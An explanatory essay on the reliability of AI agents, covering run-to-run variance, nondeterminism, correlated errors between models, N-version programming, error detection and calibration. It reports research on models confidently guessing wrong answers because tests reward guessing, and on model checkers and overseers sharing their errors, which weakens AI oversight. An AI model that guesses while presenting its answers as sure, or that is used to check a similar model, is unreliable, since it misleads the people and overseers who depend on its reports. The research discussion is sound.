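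The airline set had only 26 tasks, and each set of tasks used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The results may also overstate how consistent the agents are in practice, because people often use models at higher temperatures than the tests did.

### Tasks that change result between runs

Repeated runs of more recent models tell a similar story. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on office and personal errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. They ran each task three times. The average success rate was 49.2 per cent, which makes it possible to compare the results with those of models that behave entirely like A or entirely like B:

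| | Succeeds in all three runs | Succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Every task always has the same result | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Actual results | 32.9% | 65.6% |
| Every run has the same 49.2% chance | 11.9% | 86.9% |

The actual results are a little closer to A's pattern than to B's. About a third of the combinations of task, model and scaffold had mixed results, and the rest always succeeded or always failed.

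When each task is run more times, more tasks show both successes and failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent built on GPT-5 that operated a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In ten runs of each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78 per cent of tasks and every time on about 36 per cent, so its results were mixed on about 42 per cent.

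A model's average score can stay the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 per cent of 278 web tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3 per cent of the tasks had a different result the second time, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, shows that two models with similar average scores can differ in consistency. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59.4 per cent, so an airline that looked only at average scores would have no reason to prefer Qwen. But Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 50.7 per cent of tasks, and Gemini on only 42.5 per cent.

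The cockpit test also recorded which steps the agents left out. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in at least one of the model's other two runs of the same task. In this respect the omissions resemble lapses, like that of the nurse who forgets a dose but usually gives it on time. A knowledge-based mistake would be more likely to recur. But no one has shown that a model leaves out a step because it fails to remember an intention.

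*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when tasks with a recorded result were repeated, those recorded as successes tended to do worse and those recorded as failures tended to do better. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because a lucky run is more likely to be recorded as a success. If an agent's results vary between runs, a developer who changes its instructions and then reruns only the failed tasks will probably see better results even if the change had no effect.

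It takes many runs to tell a real gain from luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 programming tasks in which detecting a two-point improvement took about nine full runs and a one-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadrupled the number of runs needed, as is usual in statistics.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks changed between pass and fail when the researchers ran the same model twice at a temperature of zero. That setting should remove chance, because the program always picks the most likely token.

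This happens partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly.

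A company's servers process many users' requests together in batches, which get larger when more people are using the service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the computer divides up its additions, and therefore their order. If two tokens have almost the same score, heavier traffic can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

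The company's researchers asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so neither was an error, but the same process could just as well produce the right date in some texts and a wrong one in others. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test, they took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26.

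An agent built on a repeatable model can still behave differently from run to run, because the world it responds to changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined a temperature of zero with this kind of fix in three smaller agents. One of them, UI-TARS-1.5, then succeeded in 29.0 per cent of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 20.5 per cent of tasks. The remaining variation presumably came from outside the model, such as a page loading a moment later. The fix made two of the agents more consistent and the third less consistent, so randomness sometimes helped.

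Unclear instructions also caused variation. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, the agent may choose a different one each time. A date field that accepts 03/05 without specifying the order creates the same problem, and labelling the field might prevent more wrong tickets than any change to the temperature.

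### Error from bias and error from variance

Outcome consistency can't tell a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a measure that can. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The team calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Model B's error of 0.2 therefore consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 80 per cent, while Model A's is zero.

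On multiple-choice questions, the split between bias and variance depends on which wrong answers a model chooses. Suppose the right answer is B. If a model always chooses C, its error is all bias. A model that spreads its choices equally over A, C and D is also always wrong, but a third of its squared error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues asked whether more capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or by acting without a consistent aim. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 runs per question.

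The more a model reasoned or acted before finishing, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so to check whether difficulty caused this, the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up a noticeably larger share of their error. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests instead that a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. The pattern would then be a property of the questions, but users would still be right to expect more varied errors after long reasoning.

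Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error, which means error-incoherence can rise even as a model improves.

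Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. For the same reason, voting helps model B, whose errors vary from one answer to the next, but not model A, which repeats the same error.

The paper's abstract predicts a future in which AI systems sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, criticized this conclusion, objecting that a very capable model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, although it would almost never fail. He also thought the experiments on model size gave some evidence against the paper's headline claim. Co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein replied that RobertM was confusing how often a model fails with what its failures are like. But he conceded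 that parts of the team's blog post were "sloppy", and the team revised it. In another reply, the team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

These objections are mostly about superintelligent machines and do little to weaken the measure as a description of how errors recur. A more relevant limitation is that each run on the science and general knowledge questions also used different worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance there came from changing the input rather than repeating it exactly.

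Published results are enough to calculate the pass-or-fail version of the measure for newer models. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, three runs will have mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), which is three times the variance. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, about 32.7 per cent of the sets of three runs had mixed results, so the average variance was about 10.9 points out of a total error of 50.8, or 21 per cent. A similar calculation from Princeton's figures gives between 8 and 31 per cent for its 15 agents. In these tests, most of the error therefore came from tasks that were persistently hard for the agent, although it may have failed at them in a different way each time.

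Some wrong answers are also very stable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes two difficult science questions whose right answer was B. C was the majority answer in every set of runs, under several different conditions, so voting over more runs of the original question would not have corrected the error. Shuffling the options showed that errors of this kind were partly due to the options' positions.

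A misleading prompt can make errors more likely to recur. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took an economics exam in five rounds. Adding an irrelevant but distracting passage lowered their accuracy from 62.2 to 49.1 per cent and made some types of model slightly more likely to give the same answer in all five rounds. Someone who treated agreement between rounds as a sign of correctness would have trusted those models more, even though they had become less accurate.

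### People asked twice

People repeat many of their errors too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people simple questions about everyday situations, such as whether a bowl of soup on a table would get warmer or colder when someone turned on the stove. People often got such questions wrong. To test whether they had just been careless, the researchers repeated some of the questions later in the session for a second group of 70 people. This group tended to make the same errors again and even justified them. The correlation between accuracy the first and second times was 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

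These errors are more like mistakes than slips, since the people apparently meant the answers they gave. The experiment can't show how often the travel agent from Leeds would reverse a date if she filled in the same form again, because that slip depends on what else she is attending to at the time.

When people estimate the same quantity twice, their errors partly change. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, which could happen only if the errors partly differed. When people guessed again immediately, the gain was about a tenth of what a guess from another person would have added. After three weeks, it was about a third. People probably stick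 less closely to their first answer once they have had time to forget it, but much of the error evidently recurs.

Professionals can also answer the same question differently when asked again. *Noise*, a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, cites a study in which software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71 per cent on average.

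None of these experiments repeats the question under identical conditions, because nobody can return a person to the state they were in before they answered. The travel agent may remember the first form when she fills in the second, or be more tired. A researcher can run a language model 1,000 times with the same weights and the same text, and no run affects the next. Researchers can therefore measure a model's p for a single question, which is hardly possible for a person.

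The advantage shrinks once a model acts in the world. If an agent has cancelled a customer's seat and someone else has bought it, running the agent again won't recover the seat. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues consider averaging over several attempts impractical for such tasks. Researchers avoid the problem by testing agents in simulated services that they can reset, as Yang and colleagues did.

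### Programs that fail only sometimes

Ordinary programs also give different results when people think they are doing the same thing twice. In 1986 two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, received massive overdoses from a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25, and both died. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction at first. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator found that it occurred when the operator corrected the treatment settings on the screen quickly. An engineer who typed slowly might therefore conclude that the machine was fine, even though an experienced operator could trigger the fault repeatedly.

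The effect of this timing fault depended on which of two events happened first. The fault looked random to the engineers because they had not yet noticed that typing speed was part of the input.

Timing is also a common cause of flaky tests, automatic checks that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. John Micco, an engineer at Google, reported in 2016 that almost 16 per cent of the company's tests were flaky to some extent. Programmers often rerun a flaky test until it passes. This saves time if the test itself is badly written, but it can hide a fault that occasionally affects users, like the Therac-25's.

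A language model at temperature zero is flaky in much the same way, because its answer can depend on an unnoticed input, the number of other people using the server. Fixing a timing fault removes the failures it caused, but removing the effect of server load only makes the model give the same answer every time, and that answer may be wrong. If the model had a near tie between 3 May and 5 March, the customer would now always get the same one of those dates.

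### What one failure proves

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, similarly wrote in 2020 that sampling GPT-3 can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A single wrong answer proves that a model can fail, as a single failed test does for a program, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because another run might produce the right answer.

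Asked for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, GPT-4o would give the right figure, 1,611 metres, in more than 99 of 100 attempts. A user who happened to get 1,622 metres might conclude that the model hadn't learned the height.

Branwen's remark needs qualifying when the answer is easy to guess. Random guessing among four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so a high pass@10 on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of knowledge. Getting a mountain's height right to the metre even once in ten tries is much better evidence.

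Repeating a question after a failure soon shows whether the error recurs. Suppose that model A always fails on the same 20 per cent of questions, while model B has a 20 per cent chance of failing each time it answers any question. If a user considers a system equally likely to behave like either model, one failure doesn't change the odds, because both models fail equally often. If the system fails on the same question again, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of A, and after a third failure they are 25 to 1. One success on that question would rule A out.

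The airline's manager could rerun the request that produced the wrong ticket five times, using a test copy of the booking system so that no more customers are affected. If the assistant books 5 March every time, the manager can stop it from handling dates in that form until someone has dealt with the problem. If it does so only once, the manager knows only that the error is intermittent. The rate could easily be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and finding out which would take many more runs.

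## Whether different systems fail together

An airline that doesn't trust its assistant's dates could ask a second model to check each booking. The check helps only if the second model catches the first one's mistakes. If both turn 3 May into 5 March, they will agree, and the airline will trust the wrong ticket more than it did before the check.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avižienis, whose definitions of fault and failure engineers still use, helped to propose N-version programming. Several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. Like the Cybertruck's two steering motors, the versions will rarely fail together if their failures are independent. The Airbus A310 used a related method for its flaps. Two different programs ran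 side by side, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that separately written programs would fail independently. In the experiment they describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to test up to 100 radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

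The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1 per cent. But they often failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

That makes 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026).

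Some students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at one end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. These students forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

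Programs with the same fault didn't always fail together, however. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is not quite equivalent when a computer rounds numbers, but this made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson later found that many programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code.

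About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong. When they asked the students which parts had been difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch most of the errors that only one person makes, leaving the misconceptions that people share. One student typed the wrong letter in a list of coordinates, which was a slip in Reason's terms, whereas forgetting the 180-degree case was a mistake. If tests remove more slips than mistakes, well-tested programs will have more of their remaining errors in common.

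### The critics, and a repeat with AI programmers

Avižienis and three of his former students objected that the programs were the casual work of "classroom programmers", and that better methods and more testing would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where those failure rates were available. The critics' experiments had not tested for independence, but a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test for it and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. One of Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers had worked professionally for more than ten years, but that programmer's program still had failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had never had a programming job.

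A stronger objection is that if two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, no wrong answer has a majority, so the system doesn't act on one. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. That is true for an interceptor that has seconds to launch, but an airline can pass a booking to a human agent when its programs disagree.

Neither side thought voting was useless. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply an average of about one, so voting left nearly 40 times as many failures as predicted.

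In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The main cause was a shared mistake in geometry. Two conditions depended on the smallest circle that could contain three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference. When two programs in different languages both had failures, they often failed on exactly the same inputs.

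Taking the majority answer from groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a much smaller improvement than in 1986. More than half of the individual failures came from one very bad program, so much of the gain probably came from outvoting it. When two of the three programs made the same geometry mistake, the third could not outvote them.

### How often two systems are both wrong

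The chance that two systems are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation r between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the airline's assistant gets 10 per cent of dates wrong and the model that checks it gets 5 per cent wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5 per cent of bookings, or 5 in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong on about 2.5 per cent, or 25 in 1,000, although the assistant still makes 100 errors. The overlap can't exceed 50 in 1,000, because the checker makes only 50 errors.

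Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 open models judging whether statements were true. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, then measured the correlation between the errors of different models' classifiers. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 for models from different families. With another type, it was 0.42 and 0.35. In the airline example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the bookings that both models get wrong from about 29 in 1,000 to 22. A checker from a different family would therefore miss fewer errors than one from the same family, but still far more than an independent one.

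### Why better models share more errors

Two models can both be wrong about a date and still give different dates, in which case the manager would notice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They took results from two public collections of multiple-choice tests and looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong:

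| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' errors become more similar as models become more capable.

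This may be partly because of which errors remain. A weak model that doesn't understand a question may choose almost any of the wrong answers. A strong model can rule out the obviously wrong ones, so when it makes a mistake, it tends to choose the answer that is nearly right, as other strong models do. Kim and colleagues mention this possibility and say that their measure doesn't account for it. The models have also learned from much of the same text and had similar further training. No one has yet worked out how much each cause contributes.

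Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since every good model would give the same "wrong" answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same items. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the key, but leaving those items out made little difference. The result could differ for strong models, whose few remaining errors are more likely to come from mistakes in the key.

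When models choose the same wrong answers, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent.

### The limit on combining models

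Instead of having the models vote, a developer could try to send each question to the model most likely to get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any system that always takes its answer from one of its models must be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2 per cent) that no model solved. The best single model got 83.6 per cent right, and even choosing the best model for each problem could not have raised that above 94.8 per cent.

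The correlation between pairs of models does not determine this ceiling. Suppose that three models each answer four questions, and compare two cases:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: models that are wrong | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Case 2: models that are wrong | None | A and B | A and C | B and C |

A developer who measured only how often pairs of models fail together could not distinguish these two cases. In both, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair gets one question wrong together, as independence would predict. But in the first case every model gets question 1 wrong, while in the second at least one model answers each question correctly.

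Whether models all fail together also depends on the form of the question. When Chen gave models 79 multiple-choice science questions, they hardly ever all got the same question wrong. With the options removed, they all failed on 10 of the 79. With dozens of models and only a few options, one model may well pick the right letter by luck. This inflates the estimate of how accurate a system could be if it chose the best model for each question, because nobody can know in advance which model will be lucky. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four methods of choosing a model for each question, and none did appreciably better than always using the best one.

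Combining models can still work well when their answers are numbers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of events such as political decisions. He used older questions to learn how much weight to give each model, then tested the weighted combination on 94 newer ones. The combination was more accurate than any single model. Chen's ceiling doesn't apply, because a combination of 60 and 80 per cent can be 70 per cent, which neither model gave. If one model's estimates are usually too high where another's are too low, the errors partly cancel.

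### Groups of people

People's errors are correlated too. The students at two universities 3,000 miles apart had read similar textbooks and found the same geometry difficult. During a flu epidemic, two family doctors might both miss the same case of meningitis, so the patient would learn little from a second opinion.

To compare groups of people with groups of models, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the number is

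k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions.

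The comparison favors people because Kohli counted whatever most of 100 people had said as the right answer. A large majority of the people could therefore never be wrong on a question, while all nine models could. The human panels were also simulated by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 for each question, so no actual group of ten people answered every question.

The measured gap between models and people is larger in forecasting, but it is also hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that put the correlation for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. But those people answered different questions, and in forecasting the correlation depends heavily on the questions. Two forecasters who said 50 per cent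 every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because both errors would depend only on what happened. Models' errors are probably more alike than people's, but neither study reliably shows by how much.

### A million copies of one model

The most closely correlated systems are copies of the same one. Chen found that the errors in separate answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If an assistant and its checker both err 10 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

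| Who checks the assistant | Correlation | Both wrong | Assistant's errors that the checker gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent checker | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| A different model | 0.42 | 4.8% | 52% |
| The same model, sampled again | 0.80 | 8.2% | 18% |
| An exact repeat of the calculation | 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Asking a copy of the model, like voting over repeated runs, does not correct a steady error, because all the copies have the same weights. Copies of ordinary software also share their errors. Running the faulty date routine on two computers protects the airline if one computer breaks, but both will still swap the day and month.

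Suppose an airline with 1,000 check-in desks introduces a new form. If human agents staff the desks and each has a 5 per cent chance of habitually misreading the form, about 50 will do so, and almost certainly between 25 and 75. If copies of one model staff the desks and that model has a 5 per cent chance of consistently misreading the form, probably nothing will go wrong, but there is a one in 20 chance that all 1,000 desks will get the form wrong. The expected number of bad desks is 50 in both cases, but an airline that can cope with 50 at any time may not be able to cope with 1,000 at once.

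Real people would be less independent than this, because a badly designed form misleads many of them. But they learned to read dates in different places, and some would ask a colleague. Copies of a model can also differ if they receive different instructions or conversations, and intermittent errors will occur at different times in different copies.

Researchers call reliance on one system a monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a monoculture in hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When the firms used models picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model and the same ranking, the same 75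 per cent would get none. Some of them may be unsuitable, but every firm would also reject any suitable applicant whom the model ranked too low.

Monoculture helped some applicants in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because several firms made offers to the same people, who could then choose between them. The firms did worse because they missed more of the best applicants.

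People who consult the same model could also start to make the same errors. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, by comparing predictions on 179 questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what models would have predicted, but no more than expected from forecasters who were learning the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters who had little reason to copy a less accurate model. Travel agents who are unsure about an American form and all ask the airline's assistant have more reason to accept its answer.

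## Whether a system can tell that it has erred

An error does less harm if the person or system that made it detects it in time. The travel agent from Leeds might reread the confirmation, see 5 March and ring the customer. A program might stop with an error message, and a language model might reply that it isn't sure which date the customer means. Otherwise, the airline has to find the error.

### How often people notice

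Reason thought that people detect slips much more easily than mistakes. Laboratory studies mostly agree, but people in them also caught a good many of their mistakes. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reviews two experiments from the 1980s in which people thought aloud as they worked. In Allwood's, 16 people solved statistics problems. In the other, by Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people searched a database under two sets of conditions and made 1,277 errors. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), from an aviation safety reference site, gives average rates. These are the shares of errors that people missed:

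| | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood | 13% | 48% | Not given |
| Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |
| SKYbrary's averages | 14% | 27% | 30% |

People don't always manage to fix the errors they notice. SKYbrary estimates that people detect and correct about 70 per cent of slips and lapses, 50 per cent of rule-based mistakes and 25 per cent of knowledge-based ones.

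Allwood's participants mostly noticed slips suddenly, without looking for them. They discovered wrong methods about equally often through odd-looking results and through sudden realisation. They found few errors of either type through routine checks. A ticket for 5 March doesn't look odd, so the agent would have to remember which date she meant.

People may notice a smaller share of their own errors at work than in a laboratory. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer saw nine nurses make 93 errors in giving medicines. The nurses apparently noticed none of them, though a nurse who did notice might have kept quiet. Alexander also analysed pilots' reports of incidents. In the 224 reports that showed who had noticed the error, the person responsible noticed it in only 24 per cent and air traffic control in 53 per cent. The reports leave out most errors that pilots caught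 straight away, because these seldom led to an incident worth reporting.

People can also be sure of a wrong answer. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, participants made quick inferences and then rated whether each answer was right. They noticed 69.1 per cent of their errors and used a "maybe" rating only 4 per cent of the time.

People sometimes recognise an error after finishing a job, by recalling what they did. Saward studied this in *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance*. The travel agent might realise on the bus home that she had typed the day first. A language model does no further work on a finished conversation unless someone runs it again.

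### What a program checks

A program detects only the errors that its programmers wrote checks for. A booking system that checks its dates will reject a fifteenth month but accept 5 March, even if the user meant another date. *Reducing number entry errors* describes a similar problem, in which a program processes a mistyped number, such as one with an extra decimal point, as if it were valid. If a spreadsheet treats "12.50." as text and leaves it out of a total, the total will still look correct.

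The same paper notes that skilled users are more likely to miss such errors because they pay less attention to routine results. The program therefore depends on users to catch errors when they are least likely to be looking. But a check that programmers write into the system runs every time. If the system displayed the date as "5 March" and required the customer to confirm it, the customer would have a good chance of catching the swap.

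### Confidence in ten answers

A language model can give a warning that falls between an error message and silence, for example by saying that it is 70 per cent sure. The figure is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of such answers are right. It discriminates well if right answers get higher figures than wrong ones. A model can do one of these without the other. Suppose that two models each answer ten questions and get seven right:

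| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70% each | 70% each | 70% |
| Model D | 99% each | 95% each | 97.8% |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model D is badly calibrated, since it is nearly 98 per cent confident but only 70 per cent right. Its discrimination is perfect, though, so an airline could stop all three errors by refusing every booking with confidence below 97 per cent.

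A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model C scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and model D scores 1. The airline could correct D's figures by recording how often they were right, but no adjustment would help with C, because any rule would treat all ten answers alike. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents are better calibrated, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the agents' discrimination improved only unevenly.

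### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues showed that if a model can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, it will produce invalid ones after the first stage of training. For example, a model that can't tell a person's correct birthday from other dates will sometimes give the wrong date.

1. Suppose that the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. The best the model can do is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365.
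2. To use the model as a judge, Kalai and colleagues count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, here 1/364. No date reaches this threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one.
3. Half of the statements in the judge's test are true and half are false. The judge gets every true one wrong and every false one right, so its error rate is one half.
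4. According to the theorem, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice the judge's error rate, minus a correction of 1/364 for the one right date among 364 wrong ones. That comes to 99.7 per cent. A model that picks a date at random will indeed be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

The theorem has a second correction, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. It is zero in this example.

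The argument predicts some kinds of error and not others. Spelling errors become rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. In a summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference with photographs of pets. With enough examples, a classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

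Later training could reduce such errors, but most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If an answer has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

A blank scores zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L):

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
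|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

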